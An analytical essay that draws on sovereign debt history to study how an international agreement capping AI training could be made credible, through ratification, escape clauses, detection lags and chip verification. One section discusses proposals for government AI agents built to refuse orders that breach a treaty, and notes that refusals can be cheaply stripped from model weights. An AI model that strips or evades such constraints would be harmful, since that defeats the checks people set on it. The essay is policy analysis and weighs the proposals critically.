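North and Weingast thought constraints like these matter most when concern for reputation no longer restrains a ruler. A king fighting for survival cares little about whether he can borrow next year, but he still needs Parliament's approval to default. An AI agreement would need the same protection if a government came to believe that its survival depended on a breach.

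Other economists have questioned how much the new constitution improved England's credit. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that interest rates on government debt stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars. These rates moved with Dutch rates, and were no lower than those paid by European countries that protected property less well. Other interest rates in London had been falling before 1688. The enormous growth in government debt is better evidence for North and Weingast's argument, though higher taxes may explain part of it, since lenders care about a government's ability to pay as well as its willingness. If lenders took decades to trust Parliament, a rival government might not put much faith in a new law on AI either.

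Later writers extended the argument from England to democracies in general, claiming that democracies can borrow more than autocracies, and on better terms. Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh, in *Sovereign debt and regime type*, note that historical data generally support this "democratic advantage". But in newer and more extensive data, democracies get no better credit ratings than similar autocracies and default just as often.

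Cormier (2022), in *Democracy, Public Debt Transparency, and Sovereign Creditworthiness*, found that developing countries' openness about their debts does not depend on whether they are democracies. Controlling for this openness largely removed the apparent effect of democracy on creditworthiness. A rival deciding whether to trust a state to keep an AI agreement might likewise care more about whether the state admits inspectors than whether it holds elections.

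### Rules that a successor can break at a price

A government can also restrain its successors with ordinary laws. Many countries have legal limits on public debt, which they often raise or suspend. *Sovereign Risk with Endogenous Debt Limits* (Arce and Villa, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, explains why such limits can still be useful.

In their model, each government announces a ceiling on the next government's debt. The next government can exceed it, but then faces a political penalty, such as a lower chance of reelection. Lenders then worry less about dilution, so they charge less interest, even if the country borrows just as much overall. In a simple version of the model, if the penalty is large enough, the successor borrows exactly what the earlier government would have chosen.

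The economists also found that emerging economies with such rules pay interest rates 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points lower than similar economies without them. Cautious governments may be more likely to adopt rules, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Completely rigid rules can backfire, because a government that can't borrow in a crisis may default instead.

A law on AI could also discourage a breach without making it impossible, for example by requiring an open vote in the legislature before any training run above the agreed cap. A later government might win the vote, but it would lose secrecy and have to defend its decision in public. If the law raised H from 10 to 30 in the running example, the chance of detection needed to deter the breach would fall from 44% to 36%.

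### Debts of a fallen regime

Laws and constitutions give little protection against a revolution. In February 1918, the Bolsheviks canceled all of Russia's foreign loans. They canceled its domestic bonds too, but gave new ones to poor citizens who held no more than 10,000 rubles' worth. They had already nationalized the private banks and regarded their former owners as enemies. The domestic damage that normally makes a default painful therefore fell mostly on people the Bolsheviks wanted to ruin.

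In December 1905, revolutionaries in St. Petersburg warned lenders that the people would not repay the Tsar's loans if the revolution succeeded. French investors still bought much of a huge Russian loan the following year. In 1996, Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a small fraction of what French bondholders had lost.

The Bolsheviks also broke a promise about security. Russia had agreed with Britain and France in 1914 that none of them would make a separate peace, but the new government made one with Germany in March 1918. It thought its survival depended on leaving the war and felt no loyalty to the Tsar's alliances.

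International law generally holds a new government to its predecessor's debts and treaties. The doctrine of odious debt, which the Russian émigré lawyer Alexander Sack set out in 1927, would make an exception. It applies when a regime borrowed without its people's consent and spent the money against their interests, and its lenders knew this. Governments have rarely relied on the doctrine, and courts have not generally accepted it. South Africa's first democratic government repaid the debts of the apartheid state, partly to reassure investors.

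A new government could make a similar case against an AI agreement that a dictator had signed in secret to protect his own power, but it would have a weaker case against one that a legislature had openly debated and approved. This gives the parties a reason to want public ratification on both sides, even though ratification makes an agreement harder to reach. But a government that came to power promising to leave an agreement doesn't need a legal excuse to do so.

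### Who would lose from an AI breach

Banks and bondholders lose money in a default, so they have a reason to press for repayment. AI companies, by contrast, could gain from a breach. A company that trained a more capable model than the agreement allowed could win customers and military contracts, and its investors would profit.

Companies would earn these profits whether or not another state detected the breach, so the profits belong in G. In the running example, the expected cost of a breach exceeds the gain by only 5, so another 6 in profits would make the gain larger than the expected cost. If the breach also did no harm at home, the expected cost would fall from 45 to 40.

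The industry would be divided, though. A secret project would probably involve one or two companies while their competitors stayed under the cap. Those competitors would have reason to object if they found out. Company leaders who have called for slower development might also defend a limit that bound their rivals, but their support would probably weaken if they suspected foreign companies of cheating.

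An agreement could also give more companies something to lose by letting each side's chip and cloud companies sell to the other side only while both sides comply. Those companies would then lobby against a breach, much as banks lobby against a default.

Ordinary citizens might have the most to lose if a breach restarted a dangerous race. But the harm to each of them would be uncertain and possibly years away, and they would struggle to organize. The companies that stood to gain from the breach would be few, well funded and sure of what they wanted.

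### What laws, courts and voters could add

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have claimed the power to withdraw from one on their own. Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge without deciding whether he had that power. Agreements that never went to the Senate are even easier to leave. Barack Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty, and Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018.

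Congress can make it harder for a president to leave an international agreement. In 2023 it passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, although nobody has yet tested it in court. Congress could also write an AI agreement's limits into domestic law, so that if a president left the agreement, American companies would still have to obey the limits until Congress changed the law. However, the president might decline to enforce that law. Courts tend to defer to the government on national security, and they could do little about a secret project that nobody brought before them.

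Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise its rivals that it would not threaten their survival if it gained far superior AI. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. A default can hurt voters directly, but many might see a breach of an AI agreement as a success.

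One proposal is to give Congress more control over a first strike and more information about secret weapons programs. But such laws would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. In some circumstances, a president can tell only eight members of Congress about a covert operation, or delay telling Congress.

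A deeper problem is that officials who sincerely promise restraint today may leave office, or may want something different once their country has overwhelming power. Patell and Guest point out that a government can't prove its good intentions simply by spending money on reassurance, because an aggressive government would spend just as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

They think several weak measures together might still be enough, because rivals are also unsure whether the United States will gain such power or would abuse it. The measures would only have to reduce the rivals' fear below the point at which they would start a war. An AI restriction agreement requires more, since each party has to be confident enough to hold back its own development.

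An autocracy has fewer independent people who can make it keep its promises. China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2. A leader who can secure that vote could probably also get a law on AI repealed. Only something outside the leader's control, such as assets abroad or foreign inspectors, would make a Chinese promise much more credible.

Autocracies can nevertheless keep promises. Nicolae Ceaușescu's Romania paid off almost all its foreign debt during the 1980s, although its people went short of food and heating. Lenders got their money because Ceaușescu wanted to pay, and no Romanian institution could have forced him to if he had changed his mind. A ruling party may also offer more continuity than an elected president, whose successor may have campaigned against the agreement.

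### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

Officials or engineers may refuse to take part in their government's secret breach, or may reveal it. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could remove that obstacle. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, warn that an agent loyal only to its government would have no moral objections to an illegal order, no career to protect and no prison sentence to fear, and would be less likely than a person to talk to the press. They cite experiments in which machines obeyed requests to cheat much more often than people did.

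Maas and Olasunkanmi propose designing AI agents that follow a government's instructions except when doing so would violate a particular treaty. If this worked, a state could commit itself through the agents it used, and its partners might need less intrusive inspections. They limit the proposal to agents that states deploy and leave private companies' agents for later work.

Suppose a government relied on such agents to write code and run its data centers, and they all refused to work on a training run above the cap. The government would have to bring in human staff or build other agents. Either would slow the breach and so reduce the gain from it (G), and bringing in staff would also make a leak more likely. The effect would be small if the government could easily do without the agents or deceive them about the size of the run.

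Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea, in which developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. They think this could be a useful signal, but they see serious obstacles to making it a guarantee:

- Developers can't yet make models reliably refuse forbidden requests, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply remove its refusals.
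- Rivals would have to confirm that every known system had the constraint and that no secret system existed without it.
- A system that refused to design weapons could still do ordinary research that led to them.
- AI systems help build their successors, so each one would have to pass the constraint on to the next.

If a constraint survived many generations of AI, later governments might be unable to correct mistakes the developers had made or bad principles they had chosen. Arce and Villa's warning about rigid debt rules also applies to such a constraint, because a government that can't adjust it in an emergency may abandon the whole agreement.

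Weaker constraints would be easier to correct, but also easier to remove. A legislature normally has to repeal a law in public, whereas a government could retrain its AI agents in secret. Its partners would need to check which models it was running, and check again after every update.

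## Permitted exceptions and renegotiation

Arce and Villa warned that a government tied to a rigid debt rule may default in a crisis because it has no other option. Lenders have often avoided such rigidity by forgiving defaults that bad luck explains. Philip II's bankers, for example, lent to him again after defaults that followed years of low revenue. An AI agreement would also face events its negotiators did not foresee, and it could allow for them without excusing every breach.

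### A loan that doubles as insurance

In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Grossman and Van Huyck (1985) noted that defaults tend to happen in recognizably bad times, and that they are usually partial and soon followed by new borrowing. They explained this by treating a loan as partly an insurance policy that pays out in advance. The government repays more than it borrowed in good times, and less or nothing in bad ones. Lenders do not punish such an excusable default, because they expected it and charged for it. They refuse to lend again only after repudiation, the paper's term for any failure to pay that circumstances do not excuse.

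Suppose a country's income is 12 in good years and 8 in bad ones, and each year is equally likely to be good or bad. Each year the government borrows about 1.9 and puts it in safe assets, which grow to 2 by the next year. It then pays its lenders 4 if the year is good and nothing if it is bad. The lenders get 2 on average, a normal 5% return, and the country consumes 10 every year.

In a good year, the government could keep the 4 and let the country consume 14. But it would lose its insurance, and consumption would swing between 12 and 8 afterwards. If the benefit from consumption is again its natural logarithm, the gain from keeping the 4 is ln(14/10) ≈ 0.34. The loss is about 0.02 a year, but at a discount factor of 0.95 the future losses add up to 0.39, so the government pays.

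Now suppose the contract allows no exceptions, and the government owes 2 every year. Its safe assets are worth exactly 2, so the country consumes 12 or 8, just as it would without the loan. The government therefore loses nothing by refusing to pay, and lenders who foresee this will not lend. This makes the stricter contract less credible than one that permits exceptions.

Bulow and Rogoff showed that a government that repudiates its debt might be able to buy similar insurance elsewhere by paying in advance. An AI power cannot get its rival's restraint from anyone else, so this argument for exceptions may be stronger for AI than for debt.

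Exceptions can also help an agreement last. In the running example, a breach gains 40, the chance of detection is 50%, and future cooperation (V) is worth 50. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an emergency in which some party will exceed the cap whatever the penalty. If that ends the agreement, V falls to about 16 and the expected loss from a breach falls from 45 to 28, so states will cheat even in ordinary years. If the agreement instead excuses the emergency and resumes a year later, V is 45 and the expected loss is 42.5, which is still more than the gain of 40, so states will comply in ordinary years.

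### Facts that a debtor cannot fake

If lenders had to take the government's word for its harvests, it would report a bad one every year and never pay. Grossman and Van Huyck therefore assumed that lenders could verify the country's luck. They also assumed that a government could not cause its own bad times by spending a loan instead of investing it, and conceded that this assumption was weaker.

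Some bonds tie relief to facts that the debtor doesn't control. Grenada's restructured bonds of 2015 let it postpone payments after a hurricane if a regional insurance fund calculates that the damage is large enough. Grenada used the clause after Hurricane Beryl in 2024.

Argentina's 2005 exchange offer included securities that paid extra when its economy grew fast enough, but Argentina itself measured the growth. For 2013, it used a new method that put growth just below the level that would have triggered a payment. Ten years later, a London court ordered Argentina to pay investors about €1.3 billion.

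An AI agreement could safely allow an exception for an event that inspectors can confirm, such as a forbidden training run at a rival's declared data center. It would be riskier to allow one whenever a government says secret intelligence has revealed a threat, because that claim is much easier to invent.

### How debt relief has worked in practice

Few loan contracts say which circumstances excuse a default, so someone has to judge whether a government really cannot pay. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) usually does this by estimating how much debt the country can bear. It generally refuses to lend to a government with unsustainable debts unless creditors provide relief. It also pays out its loans in installments and demands reforms in return, which discourages governments from claiming they cannot pay.

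The IMF needs accurate figures to make this judgment. Phenomenal World's *Brady's Lessons* (2026) reports that Senegal discovered in 2024 that its previous government had hidden $7 billion of debt, which the IMF had missed. Governments can also use the IMF to reassure other lenders. The Republic of the Congo raised money from regional development banks during talks with the IMF, then sold a bond paying 13.7% interest and abandoned the talks.

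Relief often comes too late because creditors don't want to admit their losses. When Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not pay, American banks had lent developing countries as much as 288% of the banks' own capital. The US Treasury's first response, the Baker Plan, gave debtors more time but did not reduce what they owed, and most were in trouble again within a few years.

The Brady Plan of 1989 reduced debts. Banks accepted losses because the new bonds were easier to sell than their old loans and had US government bonds as collateral. Phenomenal World cites research by the IMF economists Neil Shenai and Marijn Bolhuis, who found that countries' debts eventually fell by about six times the initial cut, mainly because growth more than doubled in the 1990s. They attributed the faster growth to the reforms that accompanied the deals, so debt relief alone might have achieved less.

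In 2020 the G20 group of large economies set up the Common Framework, under which a debtor first reaches a deal with other governments and then seeks similar terms from private lenders. Zambia defaulted that November and spent four years in disputes among its creditors. A committee of government lenders led by China twice vetoed Zambia's deals with bondholders. Zambia also had to offer bondholders an expensive bond with payments linked to national income, and has since bought that bond back. Chad got more time to pay but no debt reduction. The IMF still considers both countries at high risk of debt distress.

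Collective action clauses let a large majority of bondholders, often 75%, accept new terms on behalf of everyone, so that a few can't block a deal. A clause covering all of Argentina's defaulted bonds together would have bound NML Capital, because nearly all the other bondholders had accepted. Many older clauses count the votes for each bond separately, so an investor can buy enough of one bond to block a deal on it. The clauses also don't bind governments that are owed money, as Zambia's bondholders discovered. An AI agreement with many parties could use a majority rule to update its limits, but the United States and China would each still need the other's consent.

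### What an exception should cost

Most trade agreements have an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend a commitment without leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argued that governments want these clauses because they cannot predict how hard their industries will press for protection. A government under severe pressure can accept a penalty, protect an industry for a while and then return to the agreement with its reputation intact. Governments are also more willing to sign because they are not permanently bound to terms that might turn out badly.

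In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments use an escape clause constantly if the penalty for using it is too low, and abandon the agreement in a crisis if the penalty is too high. Under the postwar trade agreement known as GATT, a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate exporters or accept retaliation. Governments used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They preferred antidumping duties, which required no compensation, and used them more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. Negotiators later made the main escape clause easier to use by barring retaliation for the first three years.

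A penalty for using an escape clause can partly replace proof that the exception is justified. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) considers governments that know how much political pressure they are under when others do not. If using the clause brings a penalty, a government has little reason to exaggerate a small problem. Sovereign debt carries a similar penalty in practice, since lenders usually charge a government more for a few years even after an excused default.

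In the running example, the penalty for an exception would have to be above 40, or states would use the exception to exceed the cap in ordinary years. It would also have to be below 45, the expected loss from a secret breach, or a state in an emergency would do better to cheat. If the chance of detection rose from 50% to 80%, the upper limit would rise to 72, giving negotiators a much wider range. The state could meet the penalty by idling some of its other data centers for several months or by forfeiting part of a deposit.

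Most arms control treaties have let states withdraw but not temporarily suspend their commitments. Rosendorff and Milner suggest this is because leaders face less unexpected pressure from domestic groups over weapons than over trade. AI companies would lobby hard, so an AI agreement might need a clause that allows temporary suspension, like those in trade agreements.

A government can remove a tariff when an emergency ends, but a state that trains a more capable model during one will still have it afterward. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy, since even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. Exceptions would be safer for actions a state can reverse, such as running more copies of an existing model.

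### Why a fixed AI limit loosens

An AI agreement would need some changes even without an emergency. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so a fixed cap permits more capable systems every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

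Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how far that cap would have to fall in three years to keep capability from rising. The last column shows how long a run at the new cap would take on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Cap after three years, as a share of the original | Time needed on 16 H100s |
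|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1/8 | 3 months |
| 3 times | 1/27 | 4 weeks |
| 6 times | 1/216 | 3 days |
| 60 times | 1/216,000 | 5 minutes |

At the faster rates, lowering the cap would not be enough, because a state could exceed it on hardware that nobody inspects. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. If those restrictions worked, the cap could fall much more slowly.

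### Who should change the limit

An automatic rule could lower the cap by a fixed proportion each year, so no government could delay a change by refusing to negotiate. The rate would be difficult to choose. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on computing power and on which models researchers compare. Two innovations that help more at larger scales could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If progress depends on ever-larger training runs, it would slow under a cap, and a rule based on past rates would tighten the cap too quickly. Basing the rule on models' test results instead would give developers a reason to make their models score badly.

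A panel of experts could adjust an agreement's limits in response to new evidence. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body would test models trained within the limits, and its director could lower the cap immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either could restore the looser cap. Keeping the tighter cap until both agreed to relax it would be safer, but governments might be less willing to sign on those terms.

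The parties may also want to raise the cap once they know how to build more capable systems safely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests a five-year agreement during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising it. The parties could then accept the conditions, extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke expects governments to resist handing the decision to experts who might weigh the risks differently. With a fixed term, though, companies that expect the agreement to end can spend its last years preparing to race.

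A withdrawal clause lets each government decide for itself whether to leave, but makes it wait before leaving. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), such clauses reassure states that they can leave if others do, while long notice periods protect the remaining members from a sudden exit. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about that long. A signatory could then leave in time to stay ahead of a non-signatory that had just acquired enough chips to compete. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, which gives better protection against a partner that wants to leave and race.

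### When a party says it needs a larger model for defense

Suppose the United States says that a country outside the agreement has built an AI system that can break into power grids. The United States wants to defend itself by training a model with ten times the permitted computing power. A data center with 100,000 H100s could complete the run in just over a day. China cannot tell whether the threat is real, exaggerated or invented.

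Under an automatic rule, the United States would have to do without the model or break the agreement, regardless of the claim. If the threat were serious, the agreement might collapse over a training run that China would have accepted. The rule could raise the cap whenever inspectors confirmed that another country had exceeded it, but inspectors may have no access to a country that never signed.

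A panel could examine the evidence and ask whether existing models would be good enough. It might approve a smaller run at a monitored site, with Chinese inspectors present, and require the United States to share the security fixes the model found. However, the same model could also find flaws to attack. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, China could veto the exception, so the panel would mainly help the United States make its case. If the United States withheld its evidence to protect its spies, the panel should reject the request, for the same reason that lenders should not excuse a default on the debtor's word alone.

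If withdrawal were the only option, the United States would have to give notice and remain bound for four or 12 months. The notice period would give China time to investigate and prepare for a race. But it would be too long if an attack were imminent, so a government that believed its own warning would probably break the agreement. Under Scher and colleagues' terms, the United States would also have to give up its large clusters before leaving, and could not train the defensive model at all.

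The notice period would at least leave time for a settlement. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty but changed its mind before the notice ran out. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and did not reverse it.

A panel with costly exceptions works best in this case, if it can decide within days. An automatic rule works better for routine tightening of the cap, and withdrawal works better for disputes the panel cannot settle.

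If the United States had instead accused China of exceeding the cap, it would have a stronger case for an exception. The main deterrent to cheating in an AI agreement is the threat that the cheated party will end its own restraint, so the agreement has to permit that response. But a party could then easily escape its obligations by making a false accusation. Russia alleged American violations when it suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023. An AI agreement could let an accuser suspend some of its obligations for a few weeks while inspectors investigated, and require it to resume them if the inspectors found no breach.

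### Whether easy renegotiation weakens the promise

A state that expects to renegotiate has less to fear from breaking its promise. In Bulow and Rogoff's bargaining model, an unexpected rise in world interest rates may help a debtor, because it makes lenders more impatient to settle. Similarly, the party most afraid of a renewed AI race might make the largest concessions to a partner that threatened to start one. States that expect an exception might also take fewer precautions. For example, a government could neglect its cyber defenses and then say that only a larger model could protect it.

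These are good reasons to make exceptions burdensome and hard to fake, but refusing all exceptions is also dangerous. Phenomenal World describes finance ministers who put off necessary debt restructurings because they see them as an admission of defeat, which makes the eventual losses larger. A government with no legitimate way to deal with an AI emergency might similarly hide a breach until its partners discovered it.

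The objection is much stronger when a state asks for forgiveness after exceeding the cap. Forgiving a forbidden training run lets the violator keep the model, whereas a lender that forgives a missed payment loses a known sum. An AI agreement should therefore require a state to apply for an exception first and stay under the cap until it gets an answer.

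## Detecting a breach

When a government misses a bond payment, its lenders know the same day and the rest of the market soon afterward. A forbidden training run has no due date to expose it, so the other parties to an AI agreement might never learn of it. A state that expects its breach to go unnoticed has no reason to ask for an exception or to fear a penalty.

### How detection changes the sums

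In the running example, a state gains 40 from a breach and loses 90 if the others detect it. The loss needed to deter a breach is the gain divided by the probability of detection, so halving the probability doubles the loss needed.

Slow detection also raises the gain from a breach. If each month of forbidden training is worth 5 to the state, a gain of 40 corresponds to eight months of training before detection. The table shows the loss needed to deter the breach.

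| Detection lag | 80% chance of detection | 40% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 8 months | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 16 months | 100 | 200 | 400 |

A loss of 90 is enough to deter a breach in only three of the nine cases. Inspectors who catch 40% of breaches within four months deter more than inspectors who catch 80% but take 16 months.

Monitors are also more likely to find a secret project the longer they look. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, they have a 57% chance of finding it within eight months and a 92% chance within two years. The extra time doesn't help if the project needs only eight months to succeed.

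The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, bases its detection deadlines on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the agency's target at about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. That would reduce the loss needed in the running example to 44. But inspectors are much better at detecting the diversion of declared material than at finding undeclared material. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret enrichment program while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned the program's size only after the 1991 Gulf War.

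### Governments that hid their debts

Lenders can't always see how much a government has borrowed. This part of sovereign debt is much closer to the problem of verifying an AI agreement.

In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5% of GDP, instead of the 3.7% its predecessor had reported. The final figure was above 15%. Greece had already admitted in 2004 that it had understated its deficits for years, including the 1999 figure that helped it qualify for the euro. It paid no fine then, and investors went on lending to it at almost German interest rates until 2008. After the second admission its borrowing costs rose sharply. It needed a €110 billion rescue in 2010, and in 2012 private creditors gave up more than half the face value of their bonds.

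Greece's lenders were punishing it for the size of its debts as well as for the false figures, and nobody can say exactly how much of the punishment was for each. But the mild response in 2004 shows that detection alone does little to deter breaches. The European Union gave its statistics office stronger powers to audit national accounts only in 2010. In Greece, prosecutors spent years pursuing Andreas Georgiou, the statistician who corrected the figures. In 2017 a court convicted him of breach of duty for sending them to the EU without his board's approval.

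Mozambique hid whole loans. In 2013 and 2014, three state-backed companies borrowed about $2 billion from Credit Suisse and the Russian bank VTB, supposedly for tuna fishing and coastal security. Investors knew about one loan of $850 million. The government had guaranteed the others, worth more than $1 billion, without telling parliament or the IMF. It admitted this in April 2016, about three years after the first loan and after the press had begun to report it. The IMF and foreign donors suspended their support, and Mozambique defaulted in January 2017. Credit Suisse later paid about $475 million to settle American and British cases, and a New York jury convicted Mozambique's former finance minister in 2024.

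Such cases are extreme, but underreporting is common. *Hidden Debt Revelations* (Horn et al., 2024) compared more than 50 yearly editions of the World Bank's debt statistics and found that later editions mostly revised earlier figures upward. Hidden debt tended to build up in good years and come out in bad ones, often during an IMF program or a default. Creditors also lost more in restructurings where more debt had been hidden.

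An IMF program exposes hidden debt partly because a government that needs a loan has to disclose its accounts. Senegal's hidden $7 billion in debt and the true size of Greece's deficit both came out after a change of government. Neither loan conditions nor a change of government would reliably expose a breach of an AI agreement, because a state whose secret project was going well would need little from its partners, and a ruling party that never loses power has no successor eager to expose it.

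Lenders sometimes help keep a default quiet. Horn, Carmen Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch estimated that about half of China's lending to developing countries was missing from IMF and World Bank data. Their later paper, *Hidden Defaults* (2022), found that borrowers in trouble had renegotiated Chinese loans more often than bonds, although outsiders had heard about few of these deals. A government that caught its partner breaking an AI agreement might also keep quiet, to protect a spy or to avoid restarting the race. Other parties would then be unable to respond, so p in the compliance condition has to mean the chance that the states able to impose penalties find out.

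### When an honest party looks guilty

Monitors can also suspect a state that has done nothing wrong. Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled this problem for cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high, but they can see only the market price, not one another's output, and the price also falls when demand is weak. Whenever it falls below an agreed level, they all produce more for a while and then go back to cooperating. No firm in the model ever cheats, so each of these price wars punishes honest firms for weak demand. The firms still need the price wars because each would cheat if low prices went unpunished.

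False alarms weaken deterrence because a state that might suffer the penalty anyway loses less by cheating. If f is the probability of a false alarm, the condition for keeping the promise becomes:

G ≤ (p − f) × (V + S + K + H)

With a 50% chance of detection, losses of 90 and no false alarms, a breach adds 45 to expected losses. A 5% chance of a false alarm reduces that to 40.5, barely more than the gain of 40. A 10% chance reduces it to 36, which is less than the gain, so the breach becomes worthwhile.

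When cheating is rare, an alarm is weaker evidence of a breach than it seems. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm in 90% of the years in which a state cheats and in 5% of the years in which it complies. If the state's partners put the chance of cheating at 10% before an alarm, the alarm should raise their estimate to 67%. If they start at 2%, their estimate should rise to only 27%.

The United States made this kind of mistake in the 1980s, when it accused the Soviet Union of probably testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. American analysts had estimated the size of the explosions from seismic waves, using experience from tests in Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada did, so the Soviet tests looked larger than they were. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own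 test site, which helped settle the dispute.

If any alarm ended an AI agreement for good, a 5% chance of a false alarm each year would cut the value of future cooperation roughly in half. A short suspension, as in Green and Porter's model, would do less damage. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber tested how people cope with such mistakes in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). Their subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, up to one time in eight in some games. When cooperation could be profitable, successful players often waited for a second or third apparent betrayal before they retaliated, and soon went back to cooperating. Parties to an AI agreement could safely be this patient about a suspicious power reading, but less so about evidence of a training run that might give its owner a decisive lead.

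### Inspections that reveal too much

More access reduces both kinds of error, but it can make the state that grants it less safe. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but the same transparency can show a rival where the other side's forces are and how to defeat them. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow, both will arm even though they would prefer a verified limit.

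Suppose each inspection in a year adds 10 percentage points to the chance of detecting a breach and exposes secrets worth 3 to the inspected state. The running example needs a 44% chance of detection, which requires five inspections a year and would expose secrets worth 15. If the agreement is worth 12 a year to that state, it will accept at most four inspections, which give only a 40% chance of detection.

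Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq's fears were reasonable. According to press reports in 1999, American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on the services that protected Saddam Hussein.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI. It begins with the talks of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that would have required inspectors.

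AI data centers hold a company's most valuable secrets, and perhaps a military's. A list of their locations would also help a rival considering sabotage. Limits on weapons that use AI would be even harder to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expected detailed rules for mobile devices such as these to face severe political obstacles.

Technology might ease the conflict between verification and secrecy if a chip could prove what it had computed without disclosing the model or the data. Daley warned that better analysis could also worsen it, because AI that finds more violations in inspection records can also find more secrets in them. The remaining uncertainty gives domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand still more access.

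### What each method can establish

Most proposals concentrate on chips because advanced AI needs large numbers of them and few companies can make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) review the main methods. Researchers in China and the West have begun to study these methods together. One such study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), also found that the methods differ in maturity.

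| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips factories make and who receives them | Older chips with no known owner, and what any chip is doing | Could start now with access to factories and sales records | How much computing power a state has, and where |
| Inspection of data centers | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Could start now | Hardware, layout and security |
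| Satellite images | Large data centers, often during construction | Chips, their use, and most smaller sites | In use | Little that it could not already photograph |
| Electricity monitoring | Heavy, steady loads that don't fit a site's stated business | What the electricity is for | Many meters exist, but the method is new | Power use at factories and military sites |
| Reporting by chips or attached devices | What the chips are computing | Chips without the technology | Needs more development | Possibly models and data, unless the design protects them |
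| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects whose staff keep quiet | Could start now | Whatever the witness knows |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers can increasingly split work on one model across several smaller sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the memory those chips need. Inspectors at these few places could count nearly every new chip, whether it goes to a small cluster or a large one.

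Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78%, to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. A public catalog of large data centers covers sites with only 15% of the chips.

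Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much investigators miss when the other government doesn't cooperate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half the central estimate. American authorities have hidden location trackers in some suspicious shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

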